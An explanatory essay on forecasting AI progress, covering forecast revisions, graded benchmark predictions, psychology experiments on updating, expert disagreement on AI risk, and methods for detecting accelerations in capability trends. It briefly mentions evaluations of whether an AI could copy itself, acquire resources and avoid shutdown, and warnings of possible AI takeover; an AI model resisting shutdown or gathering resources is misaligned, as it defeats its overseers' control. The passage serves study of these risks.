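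The obvious trigger for the next revision was METR's estimate, on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that five days later the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts had been the earliest, moved by about a year in twelve weeks.

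METR's finding mattered so much because it overturned the group's view of AI's contribution to research. When the group compared reality with its scenario in August, that contribution was among the measures furthest behind. On METR's figures, the speed-up due to AI was 1.7 times, five months ahead of the scenario.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and a speed-up near the low end would give much less reason to revise. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that their modelling might contain errors.

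Other people revised their dates in the same fortnight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. He also lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel's revision is more informative because he had argued earlier that models were becoming more impressive as quickly as the optimists predicted, but more useful only as slowly as the sceptics did. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics who did not change their views. His list doesn't show how much of the field changed its mind, since people who revise their forecasts are more likely to announce it. It also doesn't show who weighed METR's evidence and who followed Christiano.

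### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 against the results

Only the short-range forecasts in this record have been tested against outcomes. AI Digest ran an exercise around the start of 2025 in which 421 people forecast AI's progress to the end of that year, and Epoch AI graded the answers. Most participants had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

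| Measure at the end of 2025 | When people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, finding security flaws | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
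| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less remarkable than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% while the forecasting exercise was still open. The same model had raised the SWE-bench score to 72%, and forecasters still slightly overestimated progress on that benchmark.

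Forecasters' largest miss was on revenue, partly because the question gave an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The companies' combined revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and it grew 4.8-fold in a year. Even forecasters who tripled the correct total would have predicted only $19 billion. Forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high. OpenAI did raise it, but one event at 30% is weak evidence of bad judgement.

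Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI more than anything else, with the median forecast about three times the actual level. The AI Futures Project also overestimated it, and in August named public attention as its scenario's biggest miss. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much others think about it.

The expert panel forecast slower progress than the volunteers did. In August 2025 Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

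Todd concludes that over the previous eighteen months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that what those leaders predicted would happen within six months usually happened within six to eighteen months.

Todd scored the forecasts in October 2026, when many still had two months to run. An end-of-year forecast can prove too slow before the year ends, but it can't prove too fast until the year is over. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, may turn out to be too high. The early misses therefore make the errors look more one-sided than they were, though a forecast of 32% was still far too low when the score had already reached 94%.

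Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. First, in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often aimed halfway between the fast trend and the old one. That is reasonable if the two seem equally likely, but the forecast will miss whichever trend holds. Second, he overlooked that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees a score gain two points in one year and adds two more for the next will quickly fall behind. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. He and most other forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by the end of 2025.

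## Experiments on how people revise forecasts

When METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, some forecasters moved their forecast dates by a year and others did not change theirs. Nobody can prove which forecasters were right, because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of the evidence. Psychologists avoid this problem by using tasks whose correct answers follow from arithmetic.

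In a task that the psychologist Ward Edwards made famous, an experimenter has two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue, the other the reverse. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws twelve chips from it, replacing each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the mostly blue one, and the reverse is true of each blue chip. Four of the red chips cancel the four blue ones, and the remaining four multiply the even starting odds by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is therefore 97%.

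People's answers usually fall short of the correct figure, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found conservatism regardless of the starting odds, and its degree stayed about the same as people saw more chips. Edwards, in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), describes changes of opinion as orderly and usually proportional to the correct changes. Someone who gave three chips the weight of one would answer 76% when the correct answer was 97%.

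But Phillips and Edwards also found that conservatism shrank when each chip carried less information. When one bag was 55% red and the other 45%, Edwards's subjects even revised too far, as Massey and Wu (2005) point out in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky suggested in 1992 that people respond to how lopsided a sample looks and pay too little attention to how informative each observation is. Suppose a coin is biased, landing 70% of the time either on heads or on tails. People find four heads in five flips more convincing evidence of a bias toward heads than 32 heads in 60. But only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. It is three in the short run and four in the long one, so the correct probabilities that the coin favors heads are 93% and 97%. Griffin and Tversky's account would also explain why Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found overreaction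 to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence.

### Detecting a switch

The contents of Edwards's bags never change, but a technology forecaster often has to judge whether something has changed. Massey and Wu give two examples of businesses that misjudged this. In the late 1980s Xerox moved resources into making chips with X-rays, expecting the industry to follow, but the industry did not. A decade earlier the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market.

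Massey and Wu studied such mistakes using two bins of coloured balls. Every round began with the mostly red bin, and before each draw a computer might switch permanently to the mostly blue bin. The clearest pair of bins held 90% and 10% red balls, and the noisiest held 60% and 40%. The chance of a switch before any one draw ranged from 2% to 20%. Subjects could see these numbers on the screen throughout.

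The probability that the computer has switched depends heavily on how clear the bins are and how likely a switch is. If the first ball is blue, that probability is 69% with the clearest bins and a 20% chance of a switch, but 3% with the noisiest bins and a 2% chance.

In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago gave a probability after each of ten draws in each of 18 rounds. After a blue ball, they changed their estimates too little in 11 of the 12 conditions. Where switches were common and balls informative, the typical correct change was 23 percentage points, and people changed their estimates by 12. Where switches were rare and balls uninformative, the typical correct change was 5.6 points, and people changed theirs by 2.2. The shortfall was larger in the first case in percentage points but slightly smaller as a share of the correct change, so these figures alone are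 mixed evidence about where people underreacted more.

Massey and Wu fitted a model to the answers and found that people responded as if the chance of a switch ranged from about 3% to 10%, when it really ranged from 2% to 20%. They also treated the likelihood ratio of a single ball as if it ranged from about 2 to 5.5, when it ranged from 1.5 to 9. People noticed that conditions differed but adjusted much too little, which Massey and Wu call system neglect.

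The second experiment was a more direct test, pairing sequences that looked different but had the same correct answer. Three red balls followed by three blue ones look like a switch, but with noisy bins and a 5% chance of switching, the correct probability of a switch is only 41%. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red has no obvious pattern, yet with clearer bins and a 15% chance of switching, the correct answer is also 41%. If people's errors were only random, they would have answered both kinds of sequence alike. Instead, the 32 students tended to answer too high when switches were rare and the bins noisy, and too low when switches were common and the bins clear.

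The third experiment asked 50 students to predict the colour of the next ball and paid them nine cents for each correct prediction. They should have changed their prediction from red to blue once a switch was more likely than not to have happened. In the most stable and noisy condition, they first predicted blue when the chance that a switch had happened was on average only 11%. In the most changeable and clear condition, they waited until it was 90%. The 11% probably exaggerates the error. Four in ten balls in the noisy red bin were blue, and a student who occasionally guessed blue for variety would have counted as having detected a switch.

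People choosing between red and blue changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have, whereas people who gave probabilities in the first experiment adjusted them too little. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a number start from their last one and adjust it slightly, which is impossible when the only choices are red and blue. If experts behave similarly, a field's expectations will appear to change more slowly in a survey that asks for dates than in a record of which methods its laboratories choose.

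Technology forecasts vary along the same two lines, although the match is loose.

| How often the field changes | Signals | Example | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Clear | AI in mathematics in 2025 and 2026, where computers can check proofs | Moving too little |
| Often | Noisy | How much AI speeds up programmers, with estimates from 1.04 to 4 times | In between |
| Rarely | Clear | Go programs before 2015, which played matches with known handicaps | In between |
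| Rarely | Noisy | Press conferences about cold fusion or new superconductors | Moving too much |

The top row fits the late forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis, although neglected forecasts explain much of that case. The bottom row fits the brief excitement over LK-99, much of which came from Twitter newcomers. The plasma physicists who doubted the temperature the Soviets reported in 1968 are a counterexample, because they too had a noisy signal in a field with few breakthroughs, but ZETA had made them wary. People who have learned from experience how their evidence can mislead them may take this into account more than students do.

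### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

Experts who disagree about AI can't see the odds the way participants who were shown the bins' contents could. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change these experts' minds through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would move each side. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

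For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 22 people discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The eleven worried participants were mostly AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject, and the eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. Participants read, debated in writing and held video calls with a member of the other side. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

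| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released shortly before. Five sceptics raised their forecasts on reflection, and four lowered theirs.

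Each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as its supporters, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The two groups also gave similar chances that powerful AI, defined as software better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, would arrive by 2100. The sceptics put it at 90% and the worried group at 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over a thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to some severe harm from AI, including a halving of the population. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived.

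The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 questions that might help settle the disagreement by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by an average of 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and most measures of AI capability would narrow it less.

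A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* took the stalemate as evidence against the worried side. Superforecasters would lose little by conceding a 2% risk, he argued, whereas people who believe they are helping to save humanity have a strong motive not to doubt that belief. His point about motives is fair, but superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold medal in 2035, ten years later than it did. The experts expected it in 2030, five years late.

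### What an answer is worth

The institute compares questions by their value of information, which measures how much a forecast would change, on average, if the forecaster learned the answer. Suppose an engineer thinks a fusion plant has a 10% chance of supplying a grid by 2040, and can learn the answer to one of two questions.

- **A dramatic question:** will a small company demonstrate a working reactor next year? She thinks this has a 2% chance. If it happens, her forecast rises to 60%, and otherwise it slips to about 9%. Her average change is 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 1, or about 2 points.
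- **A dull question:** will a new magnet survive a year of testing? She thinks this has a 50% chance. If it does, her forecast rises to 16%, and otherwise it falls to 4%. Her average change is 6 points.

The dull question is worth three times as much, although the dramatic one could move her much further.

A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can seldom expect an answer to move his forecast far, so any question will look nearly worthless to him if its value is measured in percentage points. The institute therefore reports the share of a person's uncertainty that an answer would remove. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a particular event. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. By the standard measure in information theory, learning whether it happens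 removes about 5% of her uncertainty.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find valuable questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events before then that would change that probability and said by how much. The result is a tree diagram in which each event changes the odds of those below it.

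The team turned the interviews into 75 precisely worded questions, and eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The team then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative about extinction than any of the ten. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

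The comparison was a little unfair, because the interviewers had asked for questions about extinction and the sites' users had not been asked for them. Some judgements were also made in a minute or less. Even so, the absolute values were low. The best question, about AI causing deaths on a large scale and an ineffectual response, would remove about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction. A popular question about when machines would match human intelligence would remove 0.14%. Forecasters can keep revising that date without learning much about the risk of extinction, though the date would matter more to someone planning a career.

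### Forecasts with a condition attached

Both projects relied on people's guesses about how they would react to future news. In 2025 METR and the institute ran a pilot on a narrower question, whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. They asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience forecasting AI, most of whom had also done AI research.

The measure of progress was effective compute. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its better algorithms need only half the power to do the same work, its effective compute is four times as great. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

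| Condition | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, by 2027 | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition closed most of the gap, and nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts may have already expected AI to pass that test, or thought something else would hold progress back. With eight people, a single answer could also account for the half-point rise. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that take about a day, because many expected that to happen anyway.

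The two groups continued to disagree widely about how an acceleration would affect the world. They forecast the probability of four events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID, or global energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split on that and expected physical obstacles to slow its effects. METR later estimated a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which is below the pilot's threshold and so doesn't resolve the disagreement.

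Another of the institute's studies could observe people's reactions instead of asking them to imagine how they would react. In summer 2025 the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to rebuilding a virus. Beforehand, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete the three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, had the least accurate median forecasts, though the groups were small.

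Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's result and again estimated the chance that people would cause a large outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Leaving it unchanged was defensible because the trial tested 2025 models and the question was about 2028. The forecasts also moved closer together, but the participants had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's result, so some may have moved towards the group.

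### Unknown odds, careers and reputations

Massey and Wu told their subjects the contents of the bins and the chance of a switch. Forecasters of technology have to estimate the equivalents of both. The worried participants and the sceptics differed mainly over how much a given piece of evidence was worth, rather than in how quickly they updated, and a task that supplies the likelihood ratio cannot measure that disagreement. Students also learned after each round of the first two experiments whether and when the computer had switched, while a fusion physicist may see one or two comparable changes in a career. Massey and Wu's follow-up work found that practice helped only slightly, even with feedback.

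Participants in the experiments had no grant, company or published prediction to defend, and a wrong answer cost them a few cents. Massey and Wu expect people who profit from the old regime to be slower to notice the new one. They also note that changing strategy is expensive, so some delay may be sensible. When a laboratory keeps using an old method, an outsider cannot tell whether its director misread the evidence or read it correctly and judged a change too expensive.

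Each student also worked alone, so the experiments leave out herding, which may matter a good deal among experts. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each side was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. They think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new evidence, but they could not rule out deference. Their published report used aliases, which protected participants from embarrassment in a way that a signed article would not.

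The closest thing to a test on people with reputations at stake is a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, usually about their own theories. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% called it complicated. The scholars were judging their own open-mindedness, and those who agree to work with a rival are probably more willing to change their minds than those who refuse.

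## Detecting a turning point in AI capabilities

Unlike the students in Massey and Wu's experiments, someone tracking AI has only a series of noisy test results, and must judge whether a run of high scores means that progress has sped up or only that the last few models happened to do well. Factory inspectors face the same problem when they judge whether a machine has slipped out of adjustment, and statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s.

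### Fitting a line that bends

The most direct method is to fit a line that can bend once. If y is a model's measured capability and t is its release date, then

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here b is the slope up to the date τ, and c is the change in slope after it. A computer tries every possible τ and keeps the one that gives the smallest sum of squared gaps between the line and the data.

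A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because its change in slope, c, can be zero. Analysts therefore accept a bend only if it improves the fit by some minimum amount. One common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty of ln(n) for each fitted number, where n is the number of readings. A bend adds two fitted numbers, c and the bend's date τ, so with 13 readings it must reduce the sum of squared gaps between the line and the readings by about a third.

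In November 2026, OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on text from the company's own codebase. The errors were measured after pretraining, the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted a line with one bend to these results. On that line, the error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The steeper part covers nine months at most, so one or two unusually good models could account for much of the acceleration.

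### Delay and false alarms

Forecasters usually want to notice a change as it happens, when they have few readings from after it began. Suppose a measure of AI has been doubling every 7 months and begins to double every 4. The old trend gains 1/7 of a doubling a month and the new one gains 1/4, so they separate by about 0.107 doublings a month. If each reading has a standard error of half a doubling, the gap takes a little over nine months to reach two standard errors, or one doubling. By then the measure has risen fivefold.

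Combining several readings makes it possible to detect a change earlier than with a single reading. If readings came every month, their errors were independent and the starting date of the change were known, the combined evidence would reach two standard errors in six months, but in practice nobody knows the starting date.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, was designed for an unknown starting date. For each new reading, let z be its distance above the old trend in standard errors. The test keeps a running total S, which starts at zero:

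new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, shrinks the total toward its minimum of zero when readings scatter around the old trend. If the readings stay high, the total rises until it passes a threshold h, which triggers an alarm.

In the example, a reading exactly on the new trend lies 0.21 standard errors above the old trend after one month and 0.43 after two, and the gap keeps growing at that rate. With k at 0.5, the total stays at zero for two months, then reaches 1.1 in the fifth month and 4.1 in the eighth.

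| Threshold h | Alarm if readings fall exactly on the new trend | Average time between false alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Month 7 | about 3 years |
| 4 | Month 8 | about 28 years |
| 5 | Month 9 | about 77 years |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 delays detection by two months and makes false alarms about 24 times rarer, but the last column assumes monthly readings with independent, bell-shaped errors. AI companies release models irregularly, and models from one company tested on the same tasks tend to err in the same direction, so an error can persist for several readings and accumulate like a trend. Someone watching ten unrelated series with the threshold at 4 should also expect a false alarm from one of them about every three years.

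### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on software tasks and then has an AI model attempt each task six times. It fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task took a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people have about five years of relevant experience on average but little context for the task, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what a colleague familiar with the project could do.

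In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-tested 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

In both columns, the trend is faster for later starting dates, as expected if progress sped up. Between the columns, the trend since 2023 became about a quarter faster, although no model had changed. The largest revisions were to a GPT-4 version of November 2023, whose horizon fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and to GPT-5, whose horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between those two models was 4.0 doublings on the old tasks and 5.9 on the new ones. They were released 21 months apart, so the implied doubling time fell from 5.2 months to 3.6. METR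 thinks the new tasks are probably drawn from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The new tasks reduced the error. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the 95% interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which implies a standard error of about half a doubling, as in the worked example, down from about 0.9 with the old tasks. But models soon solved nearly all of the new tasks too, leaving too few failures to show where their success rate drops to half. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That implies a standard error of nearly a full doubling, and a change in doubling time from 7 months to 4 would then take about seventeen months to reach two standard errors. David Rein of METR, quoted in Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR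 added a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 were almost equally hard for the models. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may come from the way difficulty was measured. The growth since then is harder to explain this way, because it has been on longer tasks, where difficulty does rise with time.

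METR released its replacement for the outgrown tests on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new set includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who followed only coding tasks could not tell whether progress in these abilities was accelerating.

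### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that no single test has to cover the whole range from weak models to strong ones. The usual way to put such tests on one scale, which Epoch also used for a separate mathematics index, assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

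where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Old models and new ones can then be compared through the questions they share with models in between.

Epoch AI fitted a line with a break to the best scores on the index and found that they rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The same method applied to METR's time horizons gave a 40% acceleration in October 2024. The two dates are six months apart, and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared between them, in September. Fitted dates are evidently too imprecise to identify a cause on their own. They also come late. Epoch AI published its analysis at least nineteen months after the April 2024 break, since the data included a model from November 2025.

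Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test, fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and scoring them on how well they predicted the next six months. Three of four series showed strong evidence of a speed-up. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each series, so the current rate of progress is uncertain.

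The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its data best. Epoch points out that the three accelerating series consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Companies have done little of this training under WeirdML's conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a bend in its trend would have been hard to see.

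### The plateau that wasn't

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many commentators concluded that AI progress was levelling off, because the new model seemed only a little better than o3, which the company had released sixteen weeks before.

GPT-5 also disappointed some observers. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps enough for a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He judged that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster, with no very large jumps. By his figures, the horizon doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 before that, so progress was still about 50% faster than usual.

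METR's measurements at the time could have misled a reader who looked only at the last two models. The time horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 to 138 for GPT-5, a doubling time of 6.7 months, almost exactly the old trend. When METR measured both models again with its new tasks, it got 121 and 214 minutes, a doubling time of 4.5 months. Neither pair could have distinguished a 7-month trend from a 4-month one, because over the sixteen weeks between the two releases the trends differ by only 0.4 doublings, less than the error in a single measurement.

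Six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's central estimate of time horizon. The apparent plateau was a false alarm, and people could have guarded against it by comparing GPT-5 with the trend line instead of with their hopes for a new major version.

### Twice as fast, with the evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt yet to measure an acceleration in AI R&D from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took METR's staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and access to internal data on test scores, computing power and Anthropic's use of its own AI.

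METR's main public evidence that AI progress has sped up is a version of Epoch's index that Anthropic computes for its own models, including unreleased ones. Scores on this version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate, that progress is about twice as fast, covers only well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a checkable answer. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

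Anthropic redacted material to avoid helping competitors, but METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say which conclusions depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know which conclusions they are taking on trust, although they still can't check METR's estimate of how much of the speed-up AI caused. That estimate matters most for the future, because a speed-up caused by AI could lead to further speed-ups.

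Outsiders have proposed other readings of the public part. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggested, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. On this account OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced large-scale training for reasoning, and Anthropic did so in late 2025 and took the lead. If so, what looks like AI accelerating its own development may be one company catching up on a method. That company's progress should then continue along a straight line at its new slope, whereas the line should keep bending upwards if its AI speeds up research more with each model. One year of data is too little to distinguish the two explanations.

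A jump is another possibility. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. That slope is inside METR's interval, so this reading reduces the acceleration without removing it. With public models alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could argue for a jump and no change of slope at all. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

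OpenAI's falling prediction error, known as pretraining loss, is some evidence against the catching-up explanation, since it concerns a different company and a stage of training before any training for reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published this error with a proposal that companies set common limits on loss and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

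Loss is useful for detecting a turning point because, unlike scores on a set of tasks, it does not run into a ceiling. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which companies train models to solve problems and write code. Epoch traces the change of 2024 largely to that stage, so loss would have shown almost none of it.

### Naming signals in advance

A forecaster can prepare for an ambiguous result by deciding beforehand what she will watch and how much each outcome will change her forecast. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that time horizons are doubling every 4 months and a 70% chance that they are doubling every 7. Six months after a well-established reading, the fast trend predicts a gain of 1.5 doublings and the slow one 0.86. If the next reading has a standard error of half a doubling, a gain of exactly 1.5 is 2.3 times as probable on the fast trend as on the slow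 one, and she should raise her probability of the fast trend from 30% to 50%. If the gain is 0.86, she should lower it from 30% to 16%. If she waits a year instead, a result exactly on the fast trend is 27 times as probable on that trend as on the slow one, and she should raise her probability to 92%.

Once she has written these numbers down, she can't decide after a launch that she was more or less impressed than she should have been. The interviews that McCaslin and colleagues used to build their conditional trees are one way to find signals worth tracking.

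A test near its ceiling gives similar results whether or not the trend has changed, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A forecaster should therefore write down the level above which she will ignore the test, such as METR's 16 hours, and which test she will use next.

Companies can target a measure of AI progress once it is public. METR keeps its tasks private, which prevents companies from training on the answers but not from focusing on the same type of work. It is useful to also track a test that nobody is trying to do well on, as seems to be the case with WeirdML. Such a test will tend to understate progress, while popular tests overstate how general that progress is.

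A fixed threshold also creates a reason to stay just below it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company told the public that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The 0.03 difference from the threshold was far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the true speed-up, which ranged from 1.3 to 3, but it determined which side of the threshold the company reported.

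METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's November report, that Anthropic had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

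The forecaster can avoid the same trouble by revising her forecast in steps. If she plans to revise it a little at 1.5, more at 2 and more again at 2.5, no single threshold makes a large difference, so nobody gains much by turning 2.01 into 1.97.

### Refreshing on a schedule

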